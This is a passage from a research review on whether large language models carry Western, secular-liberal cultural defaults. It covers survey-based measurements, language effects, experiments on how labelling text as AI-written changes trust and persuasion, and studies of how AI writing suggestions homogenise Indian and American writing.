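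The models' estimates of each country's values were also somewhat out of date. For the 36 countries whose values had clearly moved since about 1999, Daryani and colleagues looked for the survey round that best matched each model's estimate. On average, that round was between 4.5 years (Gemini) and 7 years (Claude) older than the latest one. When asked about specific years, the models understated change. In ten countries, values had moved steadily in one direction, and the typical model estimate covered only 45 to 68 per cent of the distance. In six countries, values had moved one way and then reversed. The models reproduced both the reversal and at least half of the movement in only four of the 24 combinations of these countries and models.

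An earlier test, *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), found that models' estimates for all countries were bunched near the middle of nearly every scale. Daryani and colleagues found much less bunching. They measured how widely each of the four models spread the countries along the two dimensions, and in five of the eight cases the spread was statistically indistinguishable from the real one. The clearest exception was Claude, whose spread between traditional and secular countries was 65 per cent of the real one. The results may differ because newer models contain more information about countries' values, though the two studies also prompted the models differently.

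Daryani and colleagues came closest to measuring a default when they asked models to estimate the answers of "a population of adults" without saying where. The estimates were on average 0.49 to 0.62 away from the surveyed countries. A guess at the exact centre of the map would have been only about 0.40 away, so the estimates were off-centre. They were closest to the models' own estimates for countries such as Uruguay, Argentina, the United States and Taiwan. The Netherlands and Australia were not among the five closest for any model. These results look less north European than those of Tao and colleagues, but the 40 countries include no Nordic ones, and the models were estimating a population's answers rather than giving their own.

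### Religion in everyday advice

Many people ask chatbots how to forgive someone or save a marriage, and an answer can express values through what it leaves out. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, put 150 such questions, none of them explicitly religious, to 27 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model checked whether each answer mentioned a religion, a religious leader or a practice such as prayer at least once. On average, about 8 per cent of answers did. Grok 4.20 mentioned religion noticeably more than the others.

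The 8 per cent applies to a selected set of questions, not to how often models mention religion in general. Wingate and colleagues started with 343 questions, many of them selected because a good answer would probably need to consider religion. They asked 1,125 Americans how much they would expect an answer to each question to refer to religion, then kept the 150 questions with the largest mismatch between people's expectations and the models' behaviour, which guarantees a gap. The survey also introduced the questions as "ethical, moral or religious", which may have prompted people to think about religion.

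Some individual verdicts are also debatable. The researchers count GPT-5.4's answer to "How old is the universe?", 13.8 billion years, as an omission because it doesn't mention creation narratives. GPT-5.4 also scored zero for suggesting that a user who had made many mistakes in the past year talk to "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether models mention religion more or less often in answers about grief.

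Across all 343 questions, the correlation between people's expectations and the models' mentions of religion was only 0.26. This figure does not depend on the final selection, but the average human rating for most questions was close to "maybe", and when ratings vary so little, even a well-calibrated model could not achieve a high correlation. The study makes a good case that models seldom suggest a priest or a prayer where many Americans would find one natural, but it can't show how often models should suggest them.

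### Western names in Asian sentences

Models can also favour names, dishes or places from the wrong culture. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) tested this in nine Asian languages with sentences adapted from social media posts. Some sentences suited only a local item, as in "When I go to Korea, I absolutely have to try" followed by a blank. The researchers paired local items with Western ones and counted how often a model gave the Western item the higher probability. A model that understood the context should almost never rank the Western item higher, but in most languages the four models tested did so for 30 to 40 per cent of the pairs.

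These scores are below 50 per cent, so the models usually preferred the local item. But they hardly responded to context, which is a more serious problem. When the sentence would suit an item from any culture, such as one beginning "I'm definitely eating", the preference for Western items was only slightly higher. Miao and colleagues found the same failure to adapt in a different kind of task, involving units of measurement.

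Part of the score may reflect how a name is spelled. The researchers calculated a name's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so a name that the tokeniser splits into many tokens tends to score lower whatever its culture. Naous and colleagues found that models performed better when their tokenisers covered a language's script better.

The models favoured the West only in some respects. Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 tended to judge a sentence's mood as more negative if it contained a Western name, while Qwen 2.5 often judged sentences with Asian names as positive. Most of the models were also better at picking out Asian names from a paragraph than Western ones, except in Vietnamese and Urdu. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger models may respond better to context.

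### What changes with the language of the question

A skewed default in English would matter less to people using other languages if models took on the outlook of whichever language they were using, but *Multilingual != Multicultural* found mixed evidence that older models do this. The researchers asked nine models, in each of four languages, to imagine what ten random people would say about a topic, and compared the share in favour with survey results. In Portuguese, all nine were closer to opinion in the United States than to opinion in Portuguese-speaking countries, and in English all nine were closer to the United States than to other English-speaking countries. Only one model leaned towards the United States in Danish, and none did in Dutch. The researchers suggest that a language spoken mainly in one country gives a model a clearer signal about whose views to reflect.

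In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, from democracy to public transport. For every combination, they asked the model for ten passages supporting a position, ten opposing it and ten neutral ones. They trained a simple classifier to tell the supporting passages from the opposing ones, then used it to place the neutral passages on the scale between them. Their average position is the "neutral point". Because each model writes both sides, the researchers didn't have to decide what counts as the middle.

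The neutral point varied by language. In all 11 models, for example, neutral passages about public transport were much closer to the supporting side in Chinese than in Portuguese. On most other topics this gap shrank or reversed, so neither language leans consistently to one side. Of the variation attributable to language, topic or model, 62 per cent involved language and 12 per cent involved the model. On this measure, a user unhappy with how one chatbot frames an issue in Thai would therefore gain little by switching to another chatbot.

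Some of the effect may come from translation, because all the models received the same translated phrases. Replacing one word in the prompt with a near-synonym, such as "regarding" for "about", moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. Translation differences would have to move the neutral point considerably more than a change of synonym does to explain the whole effect.

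The shifts did not detectably follow the values of the people who speak each language. Amayuelas and colleagues compared the neutral points with World Values Survey results from 66 countries on 11 of the topics and found no significant correlation for any topic. Languages with similar neutral points did not form obvious cultural groups either. The most similar pairs included Spanish with Russian and Hindi with Swahili.

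With only 16 languages, this test could easily have missed a moderate correlation between the language of the prompt and its speakers' values. A correlation has to reach about 0.5 before a single test can distinguish it from chance. If only one of the 11 topics had a real relationship, the usual correction for multiple tests would raise that threshold to about 0.67. Still, this study gives a Thai speaker no reason to assume that an answer in Thai reflects Thai opinion.

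### How far to trust the measurements

A questionnaire is useful only if a model's answers are reasonably stable. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined three assumptions behind such tests. The first is that a model's cultural leaning stays the same when researchers present the questions differently, for example by reordering the options. The second is that a match with a culture on some issues predicts a match on others. The third is that prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. The researchers found enough problems to call for systematic robustness checks in all such work.

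Later results support their concern about stability. In the study by Amayuelas and colleagues, 88 per cent of the variation in the neutral passages was between passages by the same model on the same topic in the same language. The split was the same at a temperature of zero, so the main cause was the wording of the prompts, not chance in the sampling. The 62 per cent for language is therefore a share of the remaining 12 per cent. Averages over many prompts can still be reliable, but a single answer is weak evidence of a model's general position. Tao and colleagues used ten wordings, but varied only the description of the respondent, not the questions or the order of the options.

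Models are also hard to compare with countries because a country's position is an average over people who disagree, while a model may be asked for a single answer. In the surveys that Daryani and colleagues used, the average rating for whether homosexuality is justifiable was 3.58 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 3.21, so a reply of 10 is two standard deviations above the average. Five questions count equally towards the self-expression score on their map, and that one reply would move a model by 0.4, which is as far as the average country lies from the centre. No real country would average 10, because some of its people would always disagree, so single answers can make a model look more extreme than any population. Daryani and colleagues avoided this problem by asking models for the share of people who would choose each option.

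Numerical answers also differ from what users usually see. A chatbot asked about abortion in conversation is likely to explain several views and may decline to take sides. Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave an unusable reply in about 21 per cent of the attempts in the European study. The researchers dropped eight questions, most of them about controversial subjects or particular institutions. This makes the models easier to compare, but it excludes some of the cases where their values matter most.

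Comparisons between countries can hide large differences within them. Wightman and colleagues found that models' answers were closer to those of people who were better educated, more financially comfortable and less religious. The match score was about 0.05 higher for Protestants than for Muslims, a difference more than half as large as the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria. A person's country alone explained between 7 and 28 per cent of the variation in how well a model matched individuals, depending on the model. Fifteen social characteristics, such as education, income and religion, explained about as much. Together, country and these characteristics explained at most 43 per cent.

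Social make-up does not account for the differences between countries. When the researchers reweighted the respondents so that each country had a similar mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics, the gaps barely changed. The choice of questions did matter. The survey includes 21 items that describe a person with a certain trait, such as valuing adventure or tradition, and ask how similar the respondent is. On these items, country explained much less of how well most models matched respondents. National differences in how well models match people may therefore have more to do with public controversies than with basic personal values.

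### The lean that remains

Unstable wording makes results noisier, but noise alone would not consistently shift them in one direction. Studies using different surveys, models and methods have repeatedly found a lean towards self-expression values. GPT-4o's answers resembled those of Finns, and those of a newer group of models from American, French and Chinese companies were closest to those of Swedes. Even when Daryani and colleagues named the country, all of their four models except Gemini placed it too far towards self-expression.

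Free text shows a similar lean. Amayuelas and colleagues used another model to compare 12,318 pairs of supporting and opposing passages. It rated 14.5 per cent of the pairs as lopsided, meaning that the model that wrote them had given one side more help. Among these, the supporting side was favoured 11.5 times as often as the opposing side. Lopsided pairs were most common on gender equality, immigration and climate change, where they made up between 25 and 40 per cent of the total. These topics are close to the ones that define self-expression values on the survey map. Other judging models found fewer lopsided pairs overall, in one case only about 3 per cent, but the worst topics and the favoured side were the same.

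Exact rankings are much less reliable. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, a difference too small to be meaningful. The closest Western country also depends on the method, since the free-text answers in English and Portuguese leaned towards the United States. By default, the models' answers tend to resemble those of secular, socially liberal and well-educated people in rich Western countries, many of whose fellow citizens disagree with them. Because the closest country is uncertain, "American values" is too specific a description of this default.

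It is less certain how far the newest models' values are from those of people in the rest of the world. Wightman and colleagues compared the models' default answers only with those of Europeans and Israelis, and only in English, so their results can't show whether GPT-5.5's answers are still as far from Jordanians' as GPT-4o's were.

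## Do people give an AI's words more authority than a person's?

The secular, socially liberal lean in models' answers matters more if people defer to a model than if they treat it as one source among many. When researchers show people the same text and change only its named source, naming an AI does not measurably increase the text's influence, despite good reasons to expect deference. The AI label often lowers people's opinion of the text, but the text still persuades them.

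### Why people might defer

Communication researchers use the term "machine heuristic" for the assumption that machines are more objective than people because they have no feelings or interests of their own. Someone who thinks this way might treat a travel writer's remarks on Spanish tipping as one person's opinion but treat the same remarks from ChatGPT as information. Psychologists have also documented the opposite reaction, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a computer's advice even when it is at least as good as a human's. Aversion tends to be stronger on subjective and moral questions, including many on which cultures differ.

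Some of the clearest evidence of deference to AI comes from India. For *Because AI is 100% right and safe*, Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022) interviewed 32 people there and surveyed 459, and 79.2 per cent of those surveyed accepted AI decisions. The researchers describe an "AI authority" that influences people's actions without adequate evidence of the system's capabilities. They saw it in four attitudes: faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude. Self-blame would especially discourage users from questioning a culturally biased answer. A user who gets an odd answer about wedding gifts and concludes that she asked the question badly has no reason to doubt the model.

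The 79.2 per cent figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, because the same people might accept a bank clerk's decisions just as readily. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so its findings on attitudes to AI in general may not apply to chatbots.

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI can deserve such deference. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, summarise Hauswald's argument that AI can be an epistemic authority in the functional sense that users know less than the system, cannot see how it works and defer to it, much as they do with human authorities. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, reply that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise. According to a summary from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, they allow AI only a weak authority in certain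 contexts. Both sides could be right, since people may treat a system as an authority even if it lacks the expertise to justify this.

People can also defer to different degrees. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* discusses a strict standard called the pre-emption thesis, under which an authority's word replaces a person's own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it. Suppose a traveller thinks that 10 per cent is a fair tip and a chatbot recommends 20. She might settle on 13 or 15 if she treats the answer as evidence, but she leaves 20 if she treats the chatbot as an authority in this strict sense.

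### A foreign answer in one's own language

People might also absorb a foreign assumption without noticing that it is foreign. Barkin (2026) draws on his work as an anthropologist of Indonesia to make this argument in *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias*. In the Asia Times version, he describes a friend who asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a family dispute. The reply, in faultless Indonesian, advised the friend to put his own preferences first, speak directly and consider cutting off relatives who did not respect his boundaries, although Indonesian families tend to value consensus and harmony more.

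Barkin then tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Indonesian concepts such as *malu*. Dictionaries often translate it as "shame", but anthropologists describe something closer to an awareness of one's place among other people, which someone might feel after speaking out of turn in front of elders. The models mentioned this social side when he asked for a definition, but when he used the word in describing a situation, they treated *malu* as a private emotion to manage through self-reflection and confidence-building. As in the experiments on pumpkins and units of measurement, the models could state the local meaning but did not apply it.

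Media scholars have long known that audiences reinterpret foreign material. Barkin, who teaches at the University of Puget Sound, gives the example of Muslim viewers in Kano, in northern Nigeria, who saw Bollywood films as supporting Islamic ideas of propriety. He argues that they could do this because they knew the films came from elsewhere. In his view, a chatbot that replies attentively in the user's own language gives no such cue, so users can mistake its assumptions for shared ones. He told the university that there would be "increasingly one kind of common sense".

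Barkin's tests examined what models write, and the one reader he describes, a friend, noticed the mismatch. An Indonesian adult can compare ChatGPT's advice with plenty of experience of Indonesian families. Barkin suspects that many users would miss the mismatch, and people with less experience to draw on, such as teenagers or recent immigrants, seem most likely to. Researchers would have to study readers as well as models to find out.

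### The same words under different labels

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans each answered questions about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same GPT-4o-written message in its favour. The researchers told one group that the author was an expert AI model, told another that it was a human policy expert, and told the third nothing about the author.

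Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The rise was 1.04 points smaller under the AI label than under the human expert label, but this difference could easily be chance (the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger). Any advantage of the AI label is therefore probably less than a tenth of the message's total effect (0.80 ÷ 9.74 = 8 per cent), while a disadvantage could be as large as 30 per cent of it. Older participants responded less to the AI label, by about three points.

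The AI label also made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points). But most people who saw no label still formed a view about the author. Thirty-one per cent thought an AI had written the message, 39 per cent thought a person had, and the rest were unsure.

The content of these messages may have limited the label's effect. The researchers had GPT-4o use evidence and expert endorsements, and they suggest that readers find factual, logical prose credible whoever wrote it. A cultural default usually comes without a supporting argument. If a chatbot implies that dinner guests who arrive at 8:30 are late, a reader who doesn't know the local custom can judge the claim only by its tone and source, so a label might matter more. Gallegos and colleagues didn't test a message like that, and other label experiments have also used explicit arguments or advice.

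Whether the speaker is labeled an AI or a person seems to matter little in conversation too. In *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief with a model that argued against it. The conversations reduced their confidence in the belief, with no significant difference between those who thought they were talking to an AI tool and those who thought it was a human expert.

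*Artificial Influence?* also compared the AI label with that of an ordinary person. Its participants were 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief. Those in the treatment groups talked to GPT-4o for up to five rounds, thinking that it was ChatGPT, an expert on the topic or another survey respondent who disagreed with them. Afterwards, 29 per cent switched to the accurate version of the belief. The model was more persuasive when labelled as an expert than as a fellow respondent, but the ChatGPT label had no significant advantage over the fellow-respondent label. If the machine heuristic were at work, one would expect the effect of the ChatGPT label to depend on how objective or knowledgeable people considered AI to be, but it did not.

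The two studies made different comparisons, so their findings about experts may not conflict. People may rank an expert slightly above an AI, and an AI slightly above a stranger. Experiments of this size could then detect the gap between expert and stranger but miss the two smaller ones.

In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, an account of her work on *Artificial Influence?*, Goel (2025) concludes that the messages' content probably mattered more than their supposed author. She warns that the experiment tested only factual beliefs, such as whether immigrants commit more crime than citizens. Attitudes that rest on values or identity, such as whether there is too much immigration, may be harder to shift. The findings may therefore apply less to injunctive norms, which rest on values, than to descriptive norms, which resemble the factual beliefs tested.

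### Knowing where a chatbot comes from

If Barkin is right, people who know that a chatbot is foreign should find it easier to keep their distance from it. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested something close to this in April 2026. They had 403 American adults debate with a chatbot introduced as either "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, or "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against whatever the participant believed. The topics were whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security and whether social media makes people stupid. The researchers excluded from the analysis 40 people who failed a check on whether they remembered the chatbot's name and country.

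Before the debate, participants rated the supposedly Chinese chatbot about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on benevolence and integrity, but rated the two chatbots equally competent. After three rounds, both groups had moved towards the chatbot's position. Average agreement rose from 25.4 to 35.8 on a scale where 100 means full agreement. This rise closed 14 per cent of the gap between the starting average and full agreement, so the typical participant was weighing the arguments rather than deferring to the chatbot.

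The label did not significantly change the size of the shift, and the researchers describe the two groups as statistically equivalent. But their margin for equivalence allowed a difference of up to 0.28 standard deviations, which is about five points, or half the average shift. A large effect of the label is therefore unlikely, but the study could have missed a moderate one.

This finding counts against the idea that disclosing a chatbot's origin would protect users, though it is only a partial test of Barkin's argument. The viewers in Kano were watching films that really were Indian, whereas the Americans who encountered ZhengheAI were reading an American model's prose under a Chinese name, so there were no foreign assumptions for them to notice. The Americans also knew they were in a debate, which puts people on their guard in a way that asking about a family quarrel does not.

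General warnings about training data seem to have little effect on how much people trust a chatbot. In October 2023, German researchers showed 508 people a chat in which an AI chatbot gave advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Half also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its advice. Many people may not have taken the disclaimer in, since 55 per cent of participants failed a check on what they had learned about the data sources. But the results were similar among those who passed.

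### Lower marks, same influence

An AI label often affects people's ratings of a text more than it affects their beliefs. In mid-2024, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 2025). For half of them, the article ended with a line saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's rated accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in learning more about the policy, but it did not significantly change support for the policy.

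The penalty may have had as much to do with the BBC as with AI, because the researchers laid out the article like a BBC News page, and readers who saw no label could assume that a BBC journalist had written it. The penalty was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. At the time, 53 per cent of those asked had heard little or nothing about the technology or weren't sure, so the penalty could be smaller now that more people have used it.

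A direct comparison in Germany in February 2024 also favoured the human. The 1,059 participants read the same information about sunscreen, attributed to either "ChatAI" or a "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt". On seven-point scales, they rated the scientist higher for trustworthiness (5.64 against 5.11) and the scientist's information higher for credibility (5.38 against 4.96). They also rated the scientist as more objective, although according to the machine heuristic the chatbot should have seemed more so. They still rated the chatbot well above the middle of the scale, so it could carry considerable authority, though less than a professor.

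Algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust algorithms, should make people reluctant to accept moral advice from AI. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) had GPT-4 answer 20 dilemmas sent to The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, after showing it one of his replies as a model of style. In a pilot with 187 people, including academics, pastors and a rabbi, participants who compared GPT-4's replies with Appiah's without knowing their sources chose GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time.

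The main experiment had 642 participants in three groups. Those who saw only the dilemmas said they would prefer advice from an AI in 27.4 per cent of cases. Those who read both replies with the sources named chose the AI's in 46.8 per cent, and those who read them without the sources chose it in 53.7 per cent. The increase from the first group to the second is hard to interpret because the first group said whose advice they would prefer to receive, while the other two said which reply was more useful. The last two groups answered the same question about the same replies, so their results can be compared directly. Naming the sources lowered the AI's share by about seven percentage points.

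The experiment shows that people's general attitude to AI advice can differ widely from their judgement of a particular reply. A survey of general attitudes alone would have found strong resistance to AI on moral matters, yet participants chose the AI's reply nearly half the time once they had read it. The experiment couldn't show whether they preferred one culture's advice to another's, because both replies answered letters to an American newspaper and GPT-4 was imitating the columnist's style.

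### Authority in the prose itself

Even without a label, readers may guess from the writing how much its author knows. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) presented the same facts, figures and recommendations in three styles: a neutral, analytical one for an AI, a structured one based on principles for a financial planner, and an informal one for an online forum. When the advice had no labels, American participants rated the planner's style above the AI's on eight of ten measures. They rated the source of the AI-style advice as more knowledgeable than the source of the forum-style advice, by about a third of a standard deviation.

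Ratings of the AI-style advice for overall quality and for suiting the person's situation also rose by 0.42 standard deviations when it was falsely labelled as coming from a planner or a forum. The experiment had only 285 participants and used styles that the researchers had constructed, so it is weak evidence of how people judge actual chatbots. It does suggest that a text's style alone can convey expertise.

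This matters for the other label experiments because they give every group the same text. When all the participants read GPT-4o's prose, any authority that comes from its confident, orderly style is the same for every group, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal it. The experiments can therefore show that the word "AI" adds no authority and still miss the authority that a chatbot's style adds. The style may matter more than the label for a user asking about customs in another country.

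Many chatbots now also show steps of reasoning, or a summary of them, before they answer. Generating these steps lets a model do more computation and tends to improve its answers, but the steps may not reflect the process that produced the answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that they still encourage deference, in two stages. First, text that resembles human deliberation leads people to think the system can reason. Second, AI's reputation for superhuman performance leads them to believe it knows more than they do. People need this second belief to defer, since every adult can reason but most of us wouldn't ask a random adult to interpret a contract.

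The paper's argument is conceptual rather than experimental, though it cites evidence that explanations can raise trust even when their content is random. Visible reasoning could also lower trust in a cultural default. If the steps included "the hosts are probably American", a reader in Madrid would know what to object to. That helps only if the steps state the assumption and people read them. Discouragingly, the paper also cites evidence that fewer than 1 per cent of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to check it against the source.

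### What happens when a user objects

Alnasser and colleagues studied how 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, respond when their answers are challenged. They wrote 210 questions about health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history, and followed each model's answer with scripted objections such as "That's completely false" or "You're not qualified to advise on this." Another model classified the 32,340 replies.

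The models apologised, praised the user or otherwise sided with them socially in 85 per cent of replies, but they kept their original claim in 65 per cent of all replies. A third of replies contained an explicit apology, and in 59 per cent of those the model still kept its claim. Models softened the claim in 18 per cent of replies, dropped it in 15 per cent and replaced it with a different one in only 1.5 per cent. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8 per cent of cases, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40 per cent.

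A model should keep a true claim when a user has only said that it is false. The right response is less clear when the answer reflects a cultural default, because the answer can be right for Ohio and wrong for Java. A user who objects to such an answer and gets an apology followed by the same advice could reasonably conclude that the advice has been checked and found correct. Alnasser and colleagues simulated the objections, so their results cannot show whether real users draw that conclusion.

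The models also referred users to outside authorities much more often on some subjects than on others. When a user challenged their advice, they pointed to an authority such as a doctor or lawyer in 57 per cent of replies about health, 49 per cent about law and 33 per cent about finance. The average across all seven subjects was 28 per cent, so the other four (politics, religion, science and history) averaged only about 15 per cent. There is no separate figure for religion, but the averages suggest that models redirect users less often on subjects where customs and values matter than on those with a licensed profession to recommend.

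### Trust, use and where people live

The evidence for deference and the label experiments measure different things in different places. Kapania and colleagues asked people in India whether they accepted AI decisions, while most of the label experiments asked Americans, Britons or Germans to judge a text. Kapania and colleagues point out that researchers had mostly studied communities sceptical of AI and knew less about places where people see it as something to aspire to. An AI label that adds no authority for American readers could therefore add some for Indian readers. The Indian results do not show that it would, because someone who accepts AI decisions might accept a human expert's even more readily.

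A population's average trust in chatbots can also understate trust among the people who use them. In both German experiments, participants with a more favourable attitude to chatbots trusted the fictional chatbot more, and in the first, frequent users did too. Trust may lead people to use chatbots, or using them may build trust. Either way, the people who see the most default answers are probably not the most sceptical.

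The experiments also leave out the decision to consult a chatbot, since researchers gave participants the text. Outside the laboratory, people choose whom to ask, and trust is only one of their reasons. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, for example, relied more on AI even though they trusted human experts more.

A chatbot can influence a person more than an expert she trusts slightly more, if she uses the chatbot more often. Suppose she gives a chatbot's answers 90 per cent of the weight she gives an expert's, but consults the chatbot ten times as often. If the effects simply add up, the chatbot has nine times the expert's influence on her. In that case, a model's cultural defaults could spread widely even among people who say they trust a human more.

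Some of AI's influence may not depend on people believing what it says. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), AI drafts shifted both Japanese and American writers away from their own culture's style. This could happen because a ready-made draft is convenient, even if no one regards its source as an authority.

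## Does writing with a culturally skewed model change how people write?

Researchers can directly test whether an AI's drafts and suggestions change how people write by giving some people an AI assistant, giving others none, and comparing the texts. In these experiments, people's writing becomes more like what the assistant offers. It is harder to establish whether their writing becomes more Western in particular, or whether they mind the change.

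### Pizza, sushi and Christmas

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, used the paid-study website Prolific to recruit 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in only one country. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: three about their favourite food, celebrity or public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The first three topics invite open references to culture. The email was meant to bring out values that people seldom state, such as how to address a superior.

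Thirty-six of the Indians and 29 of the Americans wrote with GPT-4o, which suggested up to ten words at a time in grey text after the cursor, much as Gmail does. They could press Tab to accept a suggestion or keep typing to ignore it. The other 24 Indians and 29 Americans wrote unaided.

The instructions to GPT-4o didn't mention a culture, so the suggestions show its defaults. For the Indian participants, its first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. The first celebrity it suggested was almost always Western, and never the person the participant ended up writing about.

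Participants accepted only 12.3 per cent of the 12,015 suggestions they saw, but AI text still made up an average of 53 per cent of each Indian participant's essay and 42 per cent of each American's. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, gave similar tasks to 149 Indians and Americans and found a wider gap, with shares of 51 per cent for Indians and 22 per cent for Americans among those who used the assistant in the ordinary way. Everyone in that study had AI, so it can't show how the assistant changed the writing.

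The first experiment offers little evidence that the Western suggestions changed what the Indian participants wrote about. None of the 24 who wrote unaided chose sushi as a favourite food, while three of the 36 with AI did. If three of the 60 were going to choose sushi anyway, all three would land in the AI group by chance about one time in five. Nearly the same share wrote about Christmas without AI (three of 24, or 12.5 per cent) as with it (five of 36, or 13.9 per cent).

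Agarwal and colleagues report that 54 per cent of Indians chose an Indian celebrity when writing without AI (13 of 24) and 44 per cent did when writing with it (16 of 36). But the choices listed in their appendix add up to 23 of 36, or 64 per cent. The reported 16 is the number of different Indian names on the list, some of which were chosen by several people (five picked the actor Shah Rukh Khan). By the appendix's figures, Indian celebrities were slightly more popular among people writing with AI.

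The descriptions may have changed more than the choices. In writing about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, one unaided participant described earthen lamps and the worship of cows and the goddess Laxmi. Another, writing with GPT-4o, liked Diwali for "the lights and sweets" and called it a time for "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". An unaided essay on biryani mentioned the Malabar style, lemon pickle and date chutney, while one written with AI praised its "rich flavors and spices". The researchers see the AI-assisted descriptions as a Western view of Indian customs, with generic phrases replacing the details an insider would give.

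Not all the examples fit that summary. The researchers give firecrackers as a detail missing from the AI essays, but the Diwali essay written with AI mentions fireworks, oil lamps and painting the house. Another AI-assisted essay, on the south Indian new year festival of Ugadi, describes offering a special dish to the writer's deities. The paired essays also come from different people, so they can't show what any one writer would have included without AI.

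### More alike, but on whose terms?

The researchers converted each of the 472 texts into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures much of its content and wording. They measured how similar the embeddings were for texts on the same topic, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text was 0.48 when neither writer had AI and 0.54 when both did, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations (an effect size called Cohen's d). Texts by people from the same country also became more alike, with a d of 0.26 for Indians and 0.33 for Americans.

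A second test used a classifier to predict from a text's embedding whether an Indian or an American had written it. Its accuracy was 90.6 per cent on unaided texts and 83.5 per cent on those written with AI. For the emails alone, which contain few references to food or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9 per cent without AI to 60 per cent with it. That is only slightly above the 55 per cent or so that always choosing the larger group would have scored on the AI-assisted emails.

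These tests show that the groups' writing became more similar, but not which group's writing shifted towards the other's. To find out, Agarwal and colleagues compared texts that one group wrote with AI to texts that the other wrote without it. Indians' texts were more similar to unaided American texts when written with AI than without it (d = 0.22). Americans' texts were also more similar to unaided Indian texts when written with AI, but the effect was smaller (d = 0.12). The researchers concluded that the AI mainly pushed Indians towards American writing styles.

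This inference is plausible but uncertain, because the paper reports no test of whether the difference between 0.22 and 0.12 could be due to chance. The results would also fit a model that draws everyone towards its own style, since both groups would then move, and the group that used more AI text would move further. The Indians took about a quarter more of their text from GPT-4o than the Americans did, which could explain part of the gap.

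Vocabulary provides better evidence that GPT-4o's style is closer to American writing than to Indian writing. Without AI, Indians repeated words more often than Americans did. With AI, the Indians' word choice became as varied as the Americans', which hardly changed.

The changes are unlikely to have occurred mainly because the AI corrected the grammar of people who had learned English as a second language. The researchers checked this with LanguageTool, a program that applies more than 6,000 grammar rules, after turning off its spelling rules because they treated Indian names as mistakes. Errors fell by a similar amount in both groups, and the fall was statistically significant only for the Americans. The check doesn't rule out other changes that a second-language writer might welcome, such as a more idiomatic way to ask for leave.

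### How firm the numbers are

The reported significance levels are too optimistic because the similarity test treated every pair of texts as a separate observation. It compared 2,784 unaided pairs with 4,176 AI-assisted ones, but the unaided pairs come from only 53 people and the assisted pairs from 65. Each unaided American essay appears in 24 pairs, so one unusual essay affects 24 observations. This doesn't change the estimated rise in similarity from 0.48 to 0.54, but it makes the estimate much less certain than it would be if the pairs were independent. A fairer test would repeatedly shuffle the AI and no-AI labels among people and count how often a rise this large appeared by chance.

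The classifier results have a similar problem. The researchers split the texts into groups called folds. For each fold, they trained a classifier on the other folds and tested it on that one. They compared the accuracies from different folds as if they were independent, although the classifiers shared most of their training texts. The emails seem to have had only five folds in each condition.

However, the email result holds up under a simpler check. The classifier was right on about 44 of the 53 emails written without AI and about 39 of the 65 written with it. If each email counts once, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. This check ignores the chance variation that comes from training a classifier on so few emails, but it makes the email test the paper's strongest evidence that AI blurred national differences in style.

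The researchers also report a highly significant difference in how often Indians and Americans changed the model's suggestions, but their data do not support this. Indians changed at least one suggestion in 63.5 per cent of tasks and Americans in 59.4 per cent. The researchers tested this difference by having a computer resample the same tasks 100 times and treating the 100 results as new data. The resampled percentages typically varied by four or five points, so a gap of four points could easily be chance.

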